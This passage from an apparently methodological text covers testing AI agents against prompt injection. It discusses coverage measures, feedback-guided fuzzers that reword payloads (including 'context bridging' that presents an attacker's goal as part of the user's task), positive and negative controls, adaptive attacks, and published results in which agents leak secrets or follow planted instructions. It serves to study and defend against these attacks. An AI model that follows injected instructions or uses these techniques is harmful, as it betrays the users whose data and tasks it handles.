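| Support tickets, sending mail | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Support tickets, running a command | Impossible | Impossible |

Suppose none of the 160 attacks succeeded. Coverage is 60%, because only six of the ten items had any exposure. The team planned trials for eight items, which would have given 80% coverage, but in the ticket trials the agent answered from the titles and never opened a ticket, so it never received the payload.

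Requiring only one exposed trial per item is a weak criterion, because even if the attack fails in that trial, the upper 95% Wilson limit on its success rate is 79%. The team can make the criterion stricter by requiring eᵢ ≥ k for some larger k. With no successes, keeping the limit below 20% for each item takes k = 16, preferably on 16 different tasks. The disguised web attack, with 15 exposures, then no longer counts as covered, and coverage is 50%.

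Coverage in this sense depends on both the test set and the agent. The same 160 trials would cover more items with an agent that opens tickets. This is useful when comparing agents, because an agent that often gets lost will have low coverage as well as a low attack success rate.

The weakest part of the coverage measure is the list of attack types. Sources and sinks come from the agent's code and settings, but there is no natural list of the ways to word an attack. If the team splits "disguised as a procedure" into three subtypes and has tried only one, the number of possible items rises from ten to 20 and coverage falls from 60% to 30%, with no change to the tests. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general problem, which is that established testing methods need a space of possible behaviour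 bounded well enough for a sample to represent the whole, and agents weaken that condition. Two coverage figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same list, so a report should print the list next to the figure.

Testing time is another limit. An agent with five sources, eight sinks and ten attack types has 400 items, which at 16 exposures each would take at least 6,400 trials. Kahani and Bagherzadeh took almost 11 hours to test ten small systems, using mock tools and at most five attempts per item. Most teams would have to start with the most dangerous sinks and accept a lower k for the rest.

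### Whether coverage predicts that tests find faults

Measuring coverage is worthwhile only if tests with higher coverage are better at finding faults, and software testers have long disagreed about whether they are. *AgentAssay* states that higher coverage goes with more detected faults and cites its own experiments as confirmation. Those experiments report results such as token counts, delays and whether the software saved complete traces, but they do not compare coverage with faults found. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation.

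Even a strong correlation between coverage and faults found could mislead, because larger test sets tend to cover more and find more faults even if coverage itself adds nothing. A fair comparison needs test sets of the same size with different coverage, and for injection tests it would also need the same number of exposed trials.

The ten programs that Xiong and colleagues studied offer some indirect evidence. Line coverage and mutation score in the model-dependent code rise together almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 0.97. Part of this is unavoidable, since a test can't kill a mutant in a line that it never runs. Among programs with similar coverage, the scores differ a lot:

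| Program | Line coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | 54% | 35% |
| OpenHands | 55% | 42% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 53% |

Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, a tool that writes tests for model-dependent code. It added about 76% more line coverage than the best competing tool. Its tests detected 43 of 250 past bugs, while the best competitor's detected two. The tool with higher coverage therefore also found more bugs, but the difference in coverage was a poor guide to how many more.

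A related dispute is over neuron coverage, which some researchers have proposed for testing the model itself. It measures the share of a neural network's units that become active in at least one test. This resembles statement coverage, but a model has no faulty line of code for a test to run. Nobody can identify the units that make a model obey a hostile email, and a varied set of harmless texts might activate as many units as a set of attacks. If so, high neuron coverage would not show that the tests had come close to triggering the weakness.

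Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury wrote in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (August 2026) that "no widely accepted adequacy standard exists for agent testing". They say developers instead judge adequacy project by project, using criteria such as a sample of traces or an acceptable failure rate. They expect useful criteria to count patterns of behaviour instead of lines of code, and to allow for the possibility that one run may not be typical. The exposure criterion does both, but no one has shown that test sets that score higher on it find more weaknesses in agents.

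These objections are good reasons not to treat high coverage as proof of safety or set it as a target. A team that only has to fill in a table can do so with weak payloads. Low coverage is more reliable evidence because it does not depend on any correlation. If no payload from a support ticket reached the agent, the tests can't have shown how the agent treats one. In the example, the attack success rate of zero in 160 does not show that four items are uncovered. The two ticket items need tasks that make the agent open the ticket, and the two shell items need attacks that nobody has written yet.

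## Fuzzing: searching for attacks with feedback from the run

A coverage table can show that nobody has attacked an agent's shell through a web page, but someone still has to write that attack, and the first attempt may fail only because of its wording. Fuzzing automates the search for a version of the attack that works. A fuzzer generates test inputs, runs them and uses the results to choose what to try next, as ChainFuzzer did with payloads that the model refused.

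### The loop and its feedback

For ordinary software, the most common kind of fuzzer is guided by code coverage:

1. Start with a few valid inputs, called seeds.
2. Pick a seed and mutate it, for example by changing a few characters or joining two seeds.
3. Run the program on the new input and record which branches of the code it takes.
4. If the program crashes, save the input as evidence of a bug. If the input took a branch that no earlier input had taken, add it to the seeds. Otherwise discard it.
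5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the only seed for the online shop is an £80 order. A mutation to £8 takes the branch that charges postage, so the fuzzer keeps it and can mutate it further. Faults deep in a program often occur only when several conditions hold at once, and a random change rarely meets them all. The fuzzer can meet them one at a time because it keeps inputs that make partial progress. Testers call this grey-box fuzzing because it uses a little information from inside the run, whereas black-box fuzzing uses only the result.

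Grey-box fuzzing works very well on ordinary software, but *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that branch coverage is poor feedback for an agent. The harness can run the same code whether the agent reads a file or overwrites it, and it takes much the same branches whether the agent emails a colleague or sends bank details to a stranger. After a few ordinary tasks, coverage would hardly rise, so the fuzzer would discard nearly every new payload, including those that had begun to work.

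A black-box fuzzer avoids this problem by using only the outcome of the attack. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a collection of known attack templates. A language model shortens, expands or rephrases a template, combines two, or writes a new one in a similar style. AgentVigil runs each version on a set of tasks and scores it by its success rate, plus a bonus for succeeding on tasks where every earlier version had failed. It chooses what to mutate next by balancing high-scoring versions against rarely tried ones. On AgentDojo, 71% of its attacks succeeded against an agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini, nearly twice the rate of the benchmark's own attacks.

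Attacks rarely succeed against a robust agent. Until one does, every version scores zero, even if one version made the agent look up the bank details and another had no effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such sparse feedback can reduce fuzzing to a random search, so they begin with templates that already work on some tasks.

### VeriGrey step by step

VeriGrey uses the agent's tool calls as feedback. For one user task and a list of attacker's goals, it works as follows:

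1. Software around each tool records its name and arguments whenever the agent calls it.
2. VeriGrey writes one starting payload per goal from a standard template, runs the user's task with each, and stores the resulting sequences of tool calls.
3. It picks a payload and decides how many new versions to make. The payload earns one version for having led to a new tool, one for a new step from one tool to another, and one for a new sequence overall.
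4. A language model writes each new version. It receives the attacker's goal, a guess at the user's task, the old payload and the tool calls that followed it.
5. VeriGrey runs the task with the new payload. If the attacker's goal comes about, it records a vulnerability. If the attack fails but the sequence of tool calls is new, it keeps the payload for further mutation.
6. It stops when every goal has succeeded once or after 100 runs.

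In the vendor checklist example, an agent that ignores the payload might read the file and then query the database. If a new payload also makes the agent search the user's contacts, VeriGrey keeps that payload and builds on it, even though the attack has still failed.

The mutation in step 4 creates a new payload that presents the attacker's goal as a necessary part of the user's task. Zhang and colleagues call this context bridging. For example, a request to read a secret file looks suspicious to an agent fixing a bug, but less so if the payload claims that the fix depends on that file.

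How many sequences VeriGrey treats as new depends on which parts of each tool call it compares. In the published procedure, the record of each call includes its arguments. If VeriGrey compares whole records, searches for "vendors" and "vendor list" count as different sequences, and it would keep almost every payload. If it compares only tool names, an email to a colleague and an email to a stranger count as the same.

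### Results on AgentDojo

Zhang and colleagues ran one search for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with an average of 8.7 attacker goals per search. AgentVigil's code was not public, so they compared VeriGrey with a simpler black-box tool that they built, inspired by AgentVigil. This tool keeps every payload, mutates each one once and does not use context bridging. It apparently lacks AgentVigil's scoring and its method of choosing payloads, so the comparison does not show that VeriGrey is better than AgentVigil.

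The table shows the share of the attacker's goals that each tool achieved at least once:

| Model behind the agent | Black-box tool | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

In these figures, a goal counts as achieved if at least one run achieves it, so they are not ordinary attack success rates. Each goal gets about 11 runs on average if a search uses all 100. If every run had a 10% chance of achieving the goal, 11 runs would achieve it at least once in 69% of cases. A developer who read 70.7% as the chance that one hostile email succeeds would greatly overestimate that chance.

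To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues removed the feedback and the context bridging one at a time, using GPT-4.1. AgentDojo grades the goals by the number of steps they need and how sensitive the action is:

| Version | Easy goals | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGrey | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 70.7% |
| Without feedback | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% | 59.6% |
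| Without context bridging | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% | 44.0% |
| Black-box tool | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 37.7% |

Overall, the wording of the payload mattered more than the feedback. Removing context bridging lowered the success rate by 26.7 points (the published table lists 25.8, which does not match the rates it reports), while removing the feedback lowered it by 11.1. Feedback mattered most for the hard goals, where the success rate halved without it. That fits the reason for using feedback, since goals with many steps offer more partial progress to build on.

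VeriGrey uses the tool calls to decide which payloads to keep and to tell the language model what happened to the last one. The version without feedback seems to lack both uses, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. The benefit could come mostly from giving better information to the model that writes the payloads, and little from the search for new sequences.

### Results under defences

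On a random third of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues added four defences to the GPT-4.1 agent:

| Defence | Black-box tool | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeat the user's request after every tool output | 17.4% | 65.2% |
| Mark tool outputs as data and warn the model about them | 36.4% | 67.6% |
| Stop the run if a detector flags a tool output | 5.2% | 21.6% |
| Allow only the tools chosen before the task | 12.8% | 17.4% |

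A tester with only the black-box tool would conclude that repeating the user's request cuts successful attacks by more than half. But repeating the request made almost no difference against VeriGrey, probably because a payload presented as part of the user's task doesn't depend much on the agent forgetting that task.

The detector and the tool filter withstood the attacks better, but their low figures are partly due to the product blocking attacks or making them impossible, not to the model resisting them. When there was no attack, the detector also cut the share of user tasks that the agent completed from 85.0% to 50.4%.

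VeriGrey also worked on newer agents. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ten malicious add-ons from a public marketplace for OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. With each of three models, only one of the original add-ons led the agent to do harm. After VeriGrey rewrote them, using at most 20 runs per add-on, ten succeeded with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. The agents' refusal of most of the original add-ons was therefore weak evidence that they would refuse the same attacks in other words.

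### Whether a new sequence proves exposure

A payload can't influence an agent that has not received it. If the agent never opens the vendor checklist, every new sequence of tool calls comes from chance variation in the model, and VeriGrey would spend its 100 runs rewording text that the agent never reads. The log of tool calls alone does not rule this out:

| | New sequence of tool calls | Familiar sequence |
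|---|---|---|
| The model received the payload | The payload changed the agent's behaviour, or the agent varied by chance | The agent probably ignored the payload |
| The model did not receive it | The agent varied by chance | The trial is void |

A new sequence is therefore evidence that the agent's behaviour changed, but only weak evidence that the agent was exposed to the payload. The absence of a new sequence, like the absence of any other visible reaction, is poor evidence that the payload did not arrive.

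Zhang and colleagues reduce the risk by having the tester simulate a tool returning the payload. When they tested Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, the attacker controlled a security scanner, so they added a request for a security scan to the user's task so that the agent would call it. But the published algorithm never checks whether the payload arrived. It also starts its store of known sequences with attacked runs only, so a harmless sequence missing from those runs counts as a discovery when it appears later.

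Both problems are fairly easy to fix. A tester can run the user's task several times without a payload and add the resulting sequences to the store. The fuzzer can search each model input for the payload and, as *ANGLER* and *MUZZLE* do, use the result to decide whether to change the payload's position or its wording.

### ASEval and the low rate for indirect attacks

Ma, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ASEval*, generate attacks by mutation too, but without a feedback loop. Language models write ordinary conversations of several turns between a user and an agent, together with the files the agent will need. Another model then alters each conversation to include an attack. Some alterations reuse known prompt injections. Others split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces over several turns, hide it in a file, or bury it among legitimate steps. The result is 1,512 attack cases, which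 Ma and colleagues ran three times each on OpenClaw with 11 different models. The table counts a case as triggered if the attack worked in at least one of the three runs:

| How the attack arrives | Share of cases triggered |
|---|---|
| Over several turns | 51.3% |
| In a single user message | 40.9% |
| In a single tool output | 13.6% |

Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low rate in the last row: models may give more weight to the user than to tool outputs, and OpenClaw adds warnings to tool outputs. A third possibility is that some payloads never reached the model. A user message always does, but in an indirect attack the harness delivers the payload by replacing the output of a particular call, such as reading a certain file, so an agent that never makes that call never receives the payload.

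An AI judge labels each run as triggered, refused, evasive (the agent ignored or deflected the attack) or clarifying (it asked the user first). A run in which the payload never arrived would presumably be labelled evasive, as would one in which the agent read the payload and ignored it, so the 13.6% does not distinguish resistance from non-exposure.

If agents obeyed indirect payloads as often as direct ones whenever they received them, the payload would have to arrive in only about 33% of the indirect cases (13.6/40.9) to produce the whole gap. It seems unlikely that agents missed the other two thirds in all three runs, since the tasks give them reason to use those files. If the payload arrived in 70% of cases, the rate among exposed cases would be about 19%, still less than half the direct rate. So some of the gap is probably real resistance. The harness stores every tool call and its output,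 so Ma and colleagues could count the deliveries without rerunning anything.

The kinds of attack also differ between the rows. Most of the older injection techniques go into user messages, and across all forms of delivery they triggered 22.9% of cases, against 47.4% for the techniques designed for agents. Many of the multi-turn cases split a request into pieces, which is one of the techniques designed for agents. Multi-turn attacks may therefore do better than single messages partly because they use better techniques. A fair comparison would deliver the same attack in each of the three ways.

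In one published case study, the user's request leads the agent directly to the hostile text by asking it to read a planted guide and remember its rules for writing documentation. All 11 agents stored the rules and later followed them, copying passwords and other settings into a document for a new employee. Ma and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it does not measure how often such attacks succeed, but it shows that these agents have no general resistance to instructions in files.

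### Reached and triggered

Researchers comparing fuzzers for ordinary software have a standard way to distinguish non-exposure from resistance. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) puts 118 real bugs back into current versions of seven widely used programs and adds a small check beside each one. A bug is reached when the program runs the faulty line, and triggered when the input also meets the condition that makes the line go wrong. It is detected when the fuzzer flags the error.

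Reaching a bug is often much easier than triggering it. Every fuzzer reached one bug in OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections, in about ten seconds, but triggering it took up to 20 hours on average. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of the benchmark, on which three fuzzers together reached 77 of 127 bugs in 24 hours and triggered 43. Of the other 84, 50 were never reached and 34 were reached only by inputs that did not trigger them. A developer would deal with the first group by finding ways into untested code, and with the second by varying the inputs that already reach the bugs.

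In an injection test, "reached" would mean that the agent was exposed to the attack, and "triggered" that the attack succeeded. A fuzzer for agents could report both counts for each source and sink. If it reported 0 reached and 0 triggered, the attacks would need another route. If it reported 80 reached and 0 triggered, either the attacks would need better wording or the agent would be resisting them.

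The last possibility does not arise in *Magma*, where a bug exists at every location on the list. An agent may have no weakness behind a given source and sink, so "reached 80, triggered 0" can be a correct result. Even in *Magma*, only 45% of the original bugs came with an input known to trigger them, and Hazimeh and colleagues say that only those bugs can be used to measure a fuzzer's performance with confidence.

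### Deciding when to stop

A fuzzer can run indefinitely, and VeriGrey's limit of 100 runs is a matter of budget. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposes a statistical answer borrowed from ecologists, who also have to judge how much they have missed. If each kind of behaviour is a species and each run is a sighting, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows something new is

f₁ / n

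where n is the number of runs and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. If six behaviours have occurred once in 200 runs, the estimate is 6/200, or 3%.

We can see why by setting aside one of the 200 runs at random. Its behaviour is missing from the other 199 only if it is one of the six, so the chance of that is 6/200. The next run has nearly the same chance of showing a behaviour that the first 200 did not.

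If no test has exposed an error so far, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also treats the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next test will expose an error, because an error would be a new behaviour. In the example, if no attack has succeeded yet, the next run would have at most about a 3% chance of a successful attack. This bound holds only if a successful attack counts as a separate behaviour, which it may not if the tester sorts runs by tool names alone.

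The 3% is also an estimate without a margin of error. If every behaviour had occurred at least twice, the formula would give zero, but 200 runs are too few to support that estimate. The Wilson limit for 200 exposed trials without a success is 1.9%, so the Good–Turing figure does not give a tighter limit here. It is more useful for judging whether the search is still finding new behaviours.

Randomness in the model can make the estimate too high or too low. An agent that looks things up in a different order each time keeps producing one-off sequences, so the estimate stays high even when nothing relevant is new. Running each payload several times can instead make the estimate for a new payload too low. If the 200 runs consist of 20 payloads with ten runs each, a behaviour that only one payload causes may occur in several of its ten runs and so no longer count as a one-off. The tester should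 then count the behaviours that occurred with only one payload. If there are six, a new payload should reveal about 6/20, or 0.3, new behaviours on average.

Feedback adds another complication because the formula assumes that each run is a fresh draw from the same pool, while a fuzzer uses the result of the last run to choose its next input. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs with a popular coverage-guided fuzzer, using a total of 8.2 months of computing time, and found that the errors shrank as the fuzzer generated more inputs. But fuzzers for ordinary software run vastly more inputs than a search of 100 agent runs, so the errors may not shrink as much in such a short search.

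The most serious limit is that the estimate only predicts what the same fuzzer, using the same mutations on the same agent, would find next. Under the defence that repeats the user's request, the black-box tool could have stopped finding anything new while VeriGrey was still achieving most of the attacker's goals. Ordinary fuzzers show the same effect. In week-long tests by Hazimeh and colleagues, one fuzzer triggered 11 bugs that the fuzzer that led after the first day never triggered. A falling estimate gives a tester good reason to stop this search and try a different kind of mutation, but it does not show that the agent would resist the attacks those mutations produce.

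## Whether the test could reveal a weak agent

A vulnerable agent can read a weak payload and carry on with its work. Its trace then looks just like a robust agent's, with the payload in the model's input and no harm at the end. Running the same payload more often doesn't help, so the tester needs separate evidence that the test would have caught a vulnerable agent.

### Positive and negative controls

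A positive control is a system known to be vulnerable, run through the same test. If it passes, either the test is broken or the attacks are too weak. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that could serve as one, though the paper doesn't use the term. The agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model, and had secret data in its context. When the user asked for a summary of a web page, the harness automatically put a preview of the page into the model's input, including a payload with instructions to send the secret to the attacker's server. That server logged at least one request in 423 of 480 runs (88%).

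An agent as weak as qwen2.5:7b obeys almost anything. Its failures show that the harness delivers payloads and records harm, so if another agent never contacts the server, a broken web tool or a faulty log is an unlikely explanation. It is more likely that the payloads were too easy to resist, because Lan and colleagues deliberately kept them simple and explicit. The failures of qwen2.5:7b do not show that these payloads could expose a subtler weakness. To show that, the tester needs a control agent that resists crude attacks but obeys better ones.

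A negative control is a run without an attack, in which the scorer should find nothing. Lan and colleagues ran 120 of these with harmless pages, and the agent never contacted the attacker's server. The actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The control was also easy to pass, because an agent that has never seen the attacker's address can hardly send anything there. The control rules out stray traffic in the log but doesn't test the scorer on ordinary behaviour that resembles an attack. A harder control would use a harmless page that links to the same server, or a user task that needs the same tool as the attack.

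Attack-free runs can't reveal harm that the scorer misses. Lan and colleagues also tested payloads that asked the agent to send the secret in four pieces. They report that part of the secret appeared in the first request in 26.3% of those runs, and somewhere in the first three requests in 15.8%. The second figure can't be lower than the first, so at least one is wrong. More attack-free runs would not have exposed the mistake.

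### Seeding a weakness on purpose

Mutation testing is a finer check than running the test on a generally weak agent, because each mutant has one deliberate weakness, either in the agent or in its defence.

To check whether the tests can reveal a weak agent, the tester can add a line to the system prompt of the agent that reads the vendor checklist, telling it to follow any notice from the compliance department. Payloads disguised as compliance notices should then succeed more often. If the test set contains only plain orders, the attack success rate (ASR) may not change, in which case the tests would also miss this weakness if a developer introduced it by accident. The tester can also deliberately weaken a defence, for example by making an email detector skip attachments.

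The mutation score is only as good as the seeded weaknesses. People who write the attacks will tend to seed weaknesses that their attacks already cover, so someone else should choose the weaknesses.

Lan and colleagues compared several defences with 30 runs each. Their results show what such a check might find if the seeded weakness were a missing defence. The agent contacted the attacker in 20 runs when the system prompt warned it not to obey web pages, and in all 30 when the warning was removed, so the test can detect the loss of the warning. The agent also contacted the attacker in all 30 runs both with and without tags marking the page's text as untrusted. The tags may be useless, or the agent may be so weak that it contacts the attacker every time even if they have some effect. Testing a less vulnerable agent would help to tell which.

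Two other defences in the same experiment produced zeros that are hard to interpret. They inspected each web request after the model had written it, one looking for sensitive words and the other for random-looking strings. The model shouldn't have known about either filter before it made a request, so it should have tried to send the secret about as often as it did without them. But the number of runs with an attempt fell from 30 to seven with the word filter and to zero with the string filter. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes reformatted the secret and, with the string filter, avoided random-looking text. However, a reformatted secret should have passed the word filter and reached the server, and none did. Both filters may work well. The traces would show whether the agent made no attempt or the harness failed to record one.

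### Whether the agent could do what the attacker wants

Evaluators can estimate a rough ceiling on the attack success rate (ASR) by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. Damianakis and Psounis did this on AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, and counted a scenario as achievable if the agent completed the attacker's task at least once in 50 runs. They point out that most evaluations report no ceiling, so readers assume it is 100%. If the ceiling is 40%, an ASR of 30% means the attacks worked in about three quarters of the cases where they could.

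The ceiling can be too low if the agent refuses a task it could do, such as writing a ransom note for a user, so the tester should read the failed runs and separate refusals from inability. It can also be too low because some tasks are easier in the middle of a run, when the agent already has the right file open.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, check their agent attacks in that setting. They tell Qwen3.8-27B to follow the attacker's instruction at the point in the task where the tested agent would meet it, and they discard attacks the model can't carry out. This check is stricter than Shaw's ten trivial tool tasks, but it shows only that Qwen3.8-27B can carry out the remaining attacks.

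### Attacks written for the agent under test

An old set of attacks can make a new model look safer than it is. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) demonstrated this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), using the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded in only 11% of cases. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for this model, using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office suite. On tasks they had set aside for testing, their strongest attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so their success did not depend only on quirks of the office suite.

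CAISI also repeated its attacks 25 times on a set of five attacker goals. The average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for repeated attempts. As with the repeated runs in *RedTeamCUA*, the gain was far smaller than it would have been if the attempts had been independent, so the agent evidently resisted some attacks quite consistently.

Defences can look strong for the same reason models can. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues (2025), tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. According to Damianakis and Psounis, most of the twelve had rates above 90% once the attackers adapted to the defences.

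Damianakis and Psounis have newer results for current models. Their system, AutoPI, works through a list of 132 ways to construct a payload and rewrites the ones that fail. They compared it with PIMiner, which collects attack strategies in advance, and Climbing the Hill, which uses an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of AgentDojo scenarios in which each attacker succeeded at least once, and the number of techniques (out of 34) that worked on Qwen:

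| Attacker | ASR, Qwen3.6-35B | ASR, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Techniques that worked on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | 10.4% | 4.1% | 5 |
| AutoPI, trying every technique | 42.9% | 6.2% | 31 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 5.2% | 22 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed attack | 68.2% | 6.2% | 20 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 5.2% | 21 |

A tester who used only the fixed attack would have missed most of Qwen's weakness. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the adaptive attackers added little, breaking five or six of 97 scenarios compared with four for the fixed attack. The adaptive attackers differed by only one scenario on Haiku, which is too little to rank them.

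The low figures for Haiku are still fairly good evidence of robustness, because the same attackers did so well against Qwen, which was in effect the positive control. Qwen was a favourable target for them, though, since PIMiner had collected its strategies from Qwen and AutoPI used Qwen to write its payloads.

### Variety of attacks

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios on Qwen as AutoPI's full sweep, but used fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successful payloads included a claim to some kind of authority. A defence that rejected such claims might stop nearly all of these payloads and still be vulnerable to every other kind of attack.

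Damianakis and Psounis express the problem as an inequality. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the agent survives the best attacks of class c, C the set of all classes, and S the classes that a test includes. Then

min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C

because adding a class can lower the minimum but never raise it. If the agent survives 95% of scenarios against one class, 90% against another and 40% against a third, a test without the third gives 90%. An attacker who can choose freely faces an agent that survives 40%.

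Even an adaptive attacker may not find, on its own, the class of attack an agent is weakest against. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but withstood an attacker restricted to one technique in only 36%.

AutoPI's lead in variety depends partly on how one counts. The team that built AutoPI also wrote the list of techniques, so the same list guides its search and measures its results. The team tried to correct for this by labelling every attacker's payloads from the text alone. Attackers with more successes also have more chances to show different techniques. When compared at 98 successes each, AutoPI's full sweep covers about 23 techniques, PIMiner 20 and Climbing the Hill 17, a much smaller lead than in the table.

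### Borrowed attacks

Writing new attacks for every agent takes a lot of work, so testers often reuse attacks that worked on another model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that attacks optimised on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5. When the attacking program could query GPT-5 directly, about 5% of its attacks succeeded.

Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition against all the models in it, and found that success depended heavily on which model an attack had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded on the others at rates of 44% to 81%. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The competition's publicly available attacks are 95 that worked on Qwen and did not transfer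 to any of the closed models. A team that replayed only those against one of the same closed models would get an attack success rate near zero whether or not its agent was weak.

The program that writes the attacks can also fail without anyone noticing. When Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI on scenarios from the competition, the model writing the payloads declined some goals, and 24% of the sweep's attempts produced no usable payload. The scenarios that AutoPI never broke received an average of 378 attempts instead of the planned 529. A report should give the number of attacks the agent faced rather than the number planned.

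### Goals that standard tests leave out

A strong payload can still request something the agent would never do. AgentDojo's attack goals are mostly unrelated to the user's task, which may make the requests easy to recognise. Gong and colleagues built attacks with goals close to the user's task. In one banking task, the user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50. The standard attack goal is to change the user's password. Their alternatives are to schedule the payment for the wrong date, which counts as an incorrect result, or to change the amount to 51, which counts as a harmful one.

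They tried three attacks of each kind at every injection point. The table gives the share of injection points in AgentDojo where at least one succeeded:

| Model | Standard goals | Incorrect result | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |

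The comparison favours the new goals in two ways. A new goal that involves an action counts as achieved after one tool call with the right arguments, while a standard goal has to show up in the final state of the environment and may take several steps. Gong and colleagues also discarded new attacks that their helper model could not carry out, but they describe no such screening for the standard ones. They acknowledge the difference in scoring and don't claim that staying close to the user's task makes a given goal easier to achieve.

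The results on tasks without tools, such as answering questions about a document, are a fairer comparison because the same AI judge scored all three kinds of attack. Attacks aimed at incorrect answers still succeeded more often than the standard ones against all seven models, by 9 to 36 percentage points, and attacks aimed at harmful answers did so by 2 to 17 points. The attack success rate (ASR) against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injection, was 3.2% with standard goals and 36.7% with incorrect answers. A low ASR on standard goals is therefore weak evidence that an agent would resist attacks that make small changes to the user's own task, although many of those changes would also do less damage than a stolen password.

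Mistakes are a bigger problem for scoring when the attacker's goal resembles an ordinary error, such as picking the wrong date, because an agent might make that error without any attack. Gong and colleagues therefore exclude errors that also occur in an attack-free run of the same task, which gives every case its own negative control. But one clean run reliably catches only errors that happen nearly every time. If each of the three target errors came up by chance in 2% of runs, about 6% of injection points would show a false success. Such specific errors are probably rarer than that, but several clean runs would show whether they are.

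An average success rate across goals can also hide the results for the goals that matter most. CAISI tested five goals, including sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program, and success rates varied widely among the five. Emailing out the user's largest files and demanding a ransom succeeded less often than sending the harmless email but would do far more harm. CAISI recommends looking at each goal separately.

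### What published tests disclose

These tests give the reader quite different amounts of information about their own adequacy:

| Test | Exposure | Attacker effort | Denominator | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Payload in a prewritten conversation | 271,588 attempts, unevenly spread | All attempts | Every reported scenario broken on at least one model |
| CAISI | Not stated | Red-teaming hours not stated | Number of trials not stated in the text | Older attacks on the same model |
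| Damianakis and Psounis | Payload at AgentDojo's injection points | Up to 601 attempts per scenario | All scenarios | Attacker's task given directly |
| Gong and colleagues | Agent read the injection point in an ordinary run | Three fixed attacks | Injection points read in the ordinary run | Attack-free run, trial by a helper model |
| Lan and colleagues | Harness adds the page automatically | Fixed, simple payloads | All runs | 120 runs with harmless pages |

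The public competition discloses many details that affect how to interpret its ASRs. Of its 41 scenarios, 32 used both a program that checked whether the agent took the harmful action and a language model that scored whether the agent's final answer hid this from the user. Seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model. An agent that took the harmful action but told the user about it usually counted as safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the language model judged that it hid the action in only about 53% of those, which gives its published ASR of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, that second figure was about 24%, so its ASR of 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts.

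The success rates are also lower because they count attempts that were never submitted for judging. Participants could try an attack, look at the reply and then decide whether to submit it. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Most of the unsubmitted attempts were presumably failures, but nobody judged them.

The number of attempts does not fully measure attacker effort, because a few skilled participants had a large influence on the results. One person wrote all 63 attacks in a family of near-identical payloads that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, several models might have looked safer in the same competition.

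The competition also has a positive control, because participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the final results, so none of the scenarios was impossible. They succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. The other 24 are better evidence of its resistance than they would be if no model had ever failed them. The description of the competition's design mentions no runs without attacks, which would have shown how often the judges raise false alarms.

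The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model performed about as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Anthropic ran its agent safety tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the result applies to the model, not the whole product. The comparison alone doesn't include the attack success rate, the number of attempts or how many payloads reached the model. Both models could have done well simply because the attacks were weak.

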